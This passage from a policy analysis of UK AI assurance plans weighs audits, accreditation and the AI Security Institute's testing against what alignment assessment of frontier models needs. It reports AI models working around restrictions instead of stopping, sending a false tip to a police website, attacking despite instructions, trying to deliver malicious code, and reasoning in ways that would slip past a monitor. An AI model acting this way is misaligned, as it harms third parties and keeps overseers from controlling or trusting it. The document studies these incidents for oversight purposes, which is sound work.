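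*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal associated with the non-profit AVERI, defines four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks, with access to several versions of a model and some confidential documents. The second takes months and adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs and data, the ability to remove every safeguard, records of past incidents, and interviews with staff. Apollo's three days of work fell short of even the lowest level. AISI's work on Mythos 5 examined one incident in more depth than the lowest level requires, but it lacked the training records and the broad view of the company that the second level requires.

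An alignment assessment team needs someone who can build a convincing imitation of a working environment, change one fact at a time to find what causes a behaviour, and read long stretches of a model's reasoning without taking it at face value. The Mythos 5 case also required knowledge of hacking. This work has little in common with sampling a company's records, and the AI Security Institute recruits research scientists to its Red Team to do it.

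**Agreed methods.** AISI wrote its supply-chain test after the summer's incidents. No other body has adopted it as a standard, and there is no pass mark. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, which may be tolerable in a laboratory but not in a product that millions of people use.

AISI does not sell its findings, but it relies on developers for tools as well as access. In the Mythos 5 study, it used Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to simulate the exercises and classify the results. Human researchers check such automated judgements, and there may be no better tool. But to be more independent, an assessor should at least repeat part of the work with a rival company's model.

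Anthropic cooperated with AISI, which is also giving the records to METR, an independent American evaluator, for a separate review. OpenAI let two outside organisations test Astra and printed unfavourable findings. All of this was voluntary. Without a power to insist on access and a duty to publish, a company with more to hide could refuse access, or grant it on condition that the results stay private.

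*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, argues that compulsory evaluation would be necessary but not sufficient if models can conceal their capabilities.

The table compares the British instruments with these six requirements.

| Instrument | Access | Skills | Agreed methods | Independence | Power to insist | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
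| Code of ethics | None | None | None | Rules for people who sign | None over developers | Could require candid reports, but clients may keep them private |
| Skills framework | None | Could cover model testing, but auditing is likely to come first | None | None | None | None |
| Access mapping | Will list what assurers need | None | None | None | None, since it leads only to guidelines | None |
| Innovation Fund and Centre for AI Measurement | None | May help firms develop tests | Could produce better measurements | None | None | Some research outputs |
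| UKAS accreditation | Certifiers must refuse an audit without enough access | Management system auditing | For management systems, not for models | Strong | Only over companies that want a certificate | Status of certificates, not audit findings |
| AISI | Deep, but by consent | Strong | Its own, still changing | No commercial stake, but needs developers' goodwill | None | None, though it publishes a good deal |

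AISI comes by far the closest to assessing the alignment of frontier models, but it is not part of the plan for a private assurance profession. No instrument gives anyone the power to require such an assessment.

### Anthropic's certificate and its incident report

Anthropic has been through both kinds of scrutiny. In January 2025 it announced that it had obtained accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance* identifies the certifier as Schellman, one of the companies in UKAS's pilot. The accreditation must have come from another country's accreditation body, because UKAS did not accredit anyone for this standard until November 2025. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has listed the certification since October 2025.

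The certificate covers how Anthropic manages AI. The company described it as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, including its policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems. The certificate does not certify Claude, and most of the models discussed here did not exist when Schellman issued it.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

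All of this is consistent with the certificate, because a management system is supposed to help a company notice problems, investigate them and change its practices, and Anthropic did all three. It may have acted too slowly, however. *Fortune* reported that the Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could ask about that delay, find out who was responsible for reviewing the records, and check whether the company had fixed the cause.

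The same auditor could not have learned from those records how Claude would respond to a restriction. Even a good answer about monitoring might mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's own finding, from a separate incident, that one of its monitors would probably have missed an attack by Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning made the attack sound legitimate. A governance auditor can confirm that a company has a monitor and that someone reads the alerts, but finding out whether the monitor would catch a model that reasons like this requires testing it on such a model.

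### How far the British plans could stretch

It is reasonable to think the plans could extend to alignment assessment. The Innovation Fund is supposed to address the risks of highly capable systems, and the contract for the Centre for AI Measurement keeps that focus. Alignment tests would also benefit from better measurement. For example, Mythos 5 attacked despite being instructed not to in three of 25 runs (12%), but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. Statisticians at the National Physical Laboratory could help testers decide how many runs they need, and AISI could supply the tests.

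The plan to start professional certification with auditing could also help. The more demanding audits described in *Frontier AI Auditing* involve documents, governance records and staff interviews as well as experiments. A British auditor trained on management systems could do much of that work at a frontier developer, alongside researchers who test the model. At Anthropic, for example, the auditor could investigate the two-month delay while colleagues studied why Claude works around restrictions. This is the most realistic way for the new profession to contribute, and not every member would need to become a machine learning researcher.

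The government has given little sign that it intends the plans to cover alignment assessment of frontier models. It cited AISI's narrower focus on security to explain why the wider market needed its own fund. This can easily be read as a division of labour in which AISI tests frontier models and private firms check everything else. The consortium's core membership fits that reading, since it includes neither AISI nor specialist frontier evaluators.

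BCS describes assurance professionals as people who test AI systems "against agreed standards". Those standards don't exist yet for alignment, so a profession that waits for them will leave alignment assessment to AISI and a few research organisations. Auditing, the likely first specialism, is a poor fit for alignment for the same reason. For example, AISI had no criterion about imaginary personas before Mythos 5 generated some.

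The UK plans would not compel developers to accept an assessment, and this matters more than any of the points above. The plans would only make it easier for a willing developer to choose a competent assessor. Apollo was able to test Astra without a British certificate because OpenAI allowed it to. If OpenAI had refused, a certificate would not have given Apollo access.

### A proposal to join AISI to the market

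Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested in November 2026 that AISI should help build the private market. They argue that some uses of AI, especially in critical national infrastructure such as energy, will need "sovereign assurance", meaning domestic firms that can evaluate models to a high standard. AISI would help establish the requirements, and UKAS would certify (in its own terms, accredit) the firms that met them, giving public bodies a list of suppliers to choose from. Certification would also help those firms win private customers.

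Suppose an electricity grid operator wants to use an AI agent to schedule repairs. Under this scheme, the operator could hire an accredited firm to run tests specified by AISI, including tests of whether the agent stays within its authorised scope when a task becomes difficult. The results would be far more informative than the developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The scheme would also create demand for assurance, which the 2025 roadmap did very little to stimulate.

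The proposal addresses methods, skills and independence, three of the six requirements, but does less for access. The grid operator could let the firm test the agent through the service the operator had bought, but the firm could not see the model's full reasoning or run the model without safeguards unless the developer agreed. The state's buying power could help, because a developer that wants public contracts has a reason to agree. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support government procurement, and access for assessors would be a good first condition for public contracts.

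The obvious objection is that AISI already has too much to do. Its hundred or so technical staff have to test new models, investigate incidents and help with international standards. Even for Astra, one of the most important releases of the year, the institute ran out of time to test how well monitors could oversee the model on long tasks. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung, who had helped build up the institute's research, would give up her full-time post as its chief technology officer at the end of September.

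AISI would have to revise the requirements for assurance firms repeatedly. It had to improve its simulator substantially because Astra noticed mistakes in earlier versions, and a firm accredited for the old version would have been selling an outdated test within months. AISI would also have to help UKAS find assessors who understood the requirements.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff and point out that doing less testing before release would free some capacity. But AISI learns how new models misbehave largely by testing them, so if it tested less, it would soon have less to teach. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also make the existing market sound readier than it is when they credit an "organic ecosystem" around AISI and the Bletchley summit with creating 12,500 jobs, most of which are probably at companies that develop AI.

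A narrower version looks feasible. AISI could publish one or two tests that it already uses, with the scenarios and grading instructions, and UKAS could accredit laboratories to run them. Each laboratory would need to prove that its version worked, and could use Mythos 5 as a reference, because the model has attacked a real person and repeated the behaviour in most of AISI's simulations. If its test found no misbehaviour in Mythos 5, the laboratory would have to explain why. This would validate only one test for one kind of misbehaviour, and Anthropic would have to keep the model available. But it would give UKAS something definite to assess and take much less of AISI's time than supervising a whole industry.

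AISI would have to keep some scenarios secret from developers, but it could share them with accredited laboratories under confidentiality agreements or use a secure enclave.

### Demand from the United States

The UK has concentrated on the supply of assessors, while the United States has begun to create demand for them. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

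The White House is moving faster, without a law. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed an accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan built around independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for carrying it out. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

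A US accord gives six technology companies until 31 December to each set up an internal team to monitor the safety of their models and hire an external auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is not binding, and a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty.

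The four-week deadline is for hiring an auditor, so the audit itself can come later. Four weeks is long enough to sign a contract but would be tight for even the lowest level of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The audit's value will depend on whether the auditor can read the model's reasoning, run the model without safeguards and publish its findings. The deadline does not settle any of these. A developer could meet it by hiring an accountancy firm to review its procedures, or by hiring an organisation like Apollo and giving it months instead of days.

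The American measures could still do more for British frontier evaluators than anything in the UK's own plans. Six of the richest companies in the world will soon need auditors, and few organisations have tested a frontier model for alignment. Apollo is one of them, and former AISI staff could found others. The British profession will not be established in time for the first contracts, because the consortium's code and skills framework are not due until June 2027 and certification will come later. The Illinois audits are a more realistic target. If the UK had a credential for frontier auditors by the end of 2027, a developer seeking its first compulsory audit might accept it as evidence of competence, provided that the Illinois rules allowed foreign auditors.

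For that to happen, the credential would have to test whether its holders can investigate a model. A certificate in ethics and management systems would not distinguish a British firm from the large accountancy firms that already sell those services in America. The consortium has about six months left to add an advanced specialism in model testing to the skills framework. It could do so with AISI's help and examine candidates on models that have known faults.
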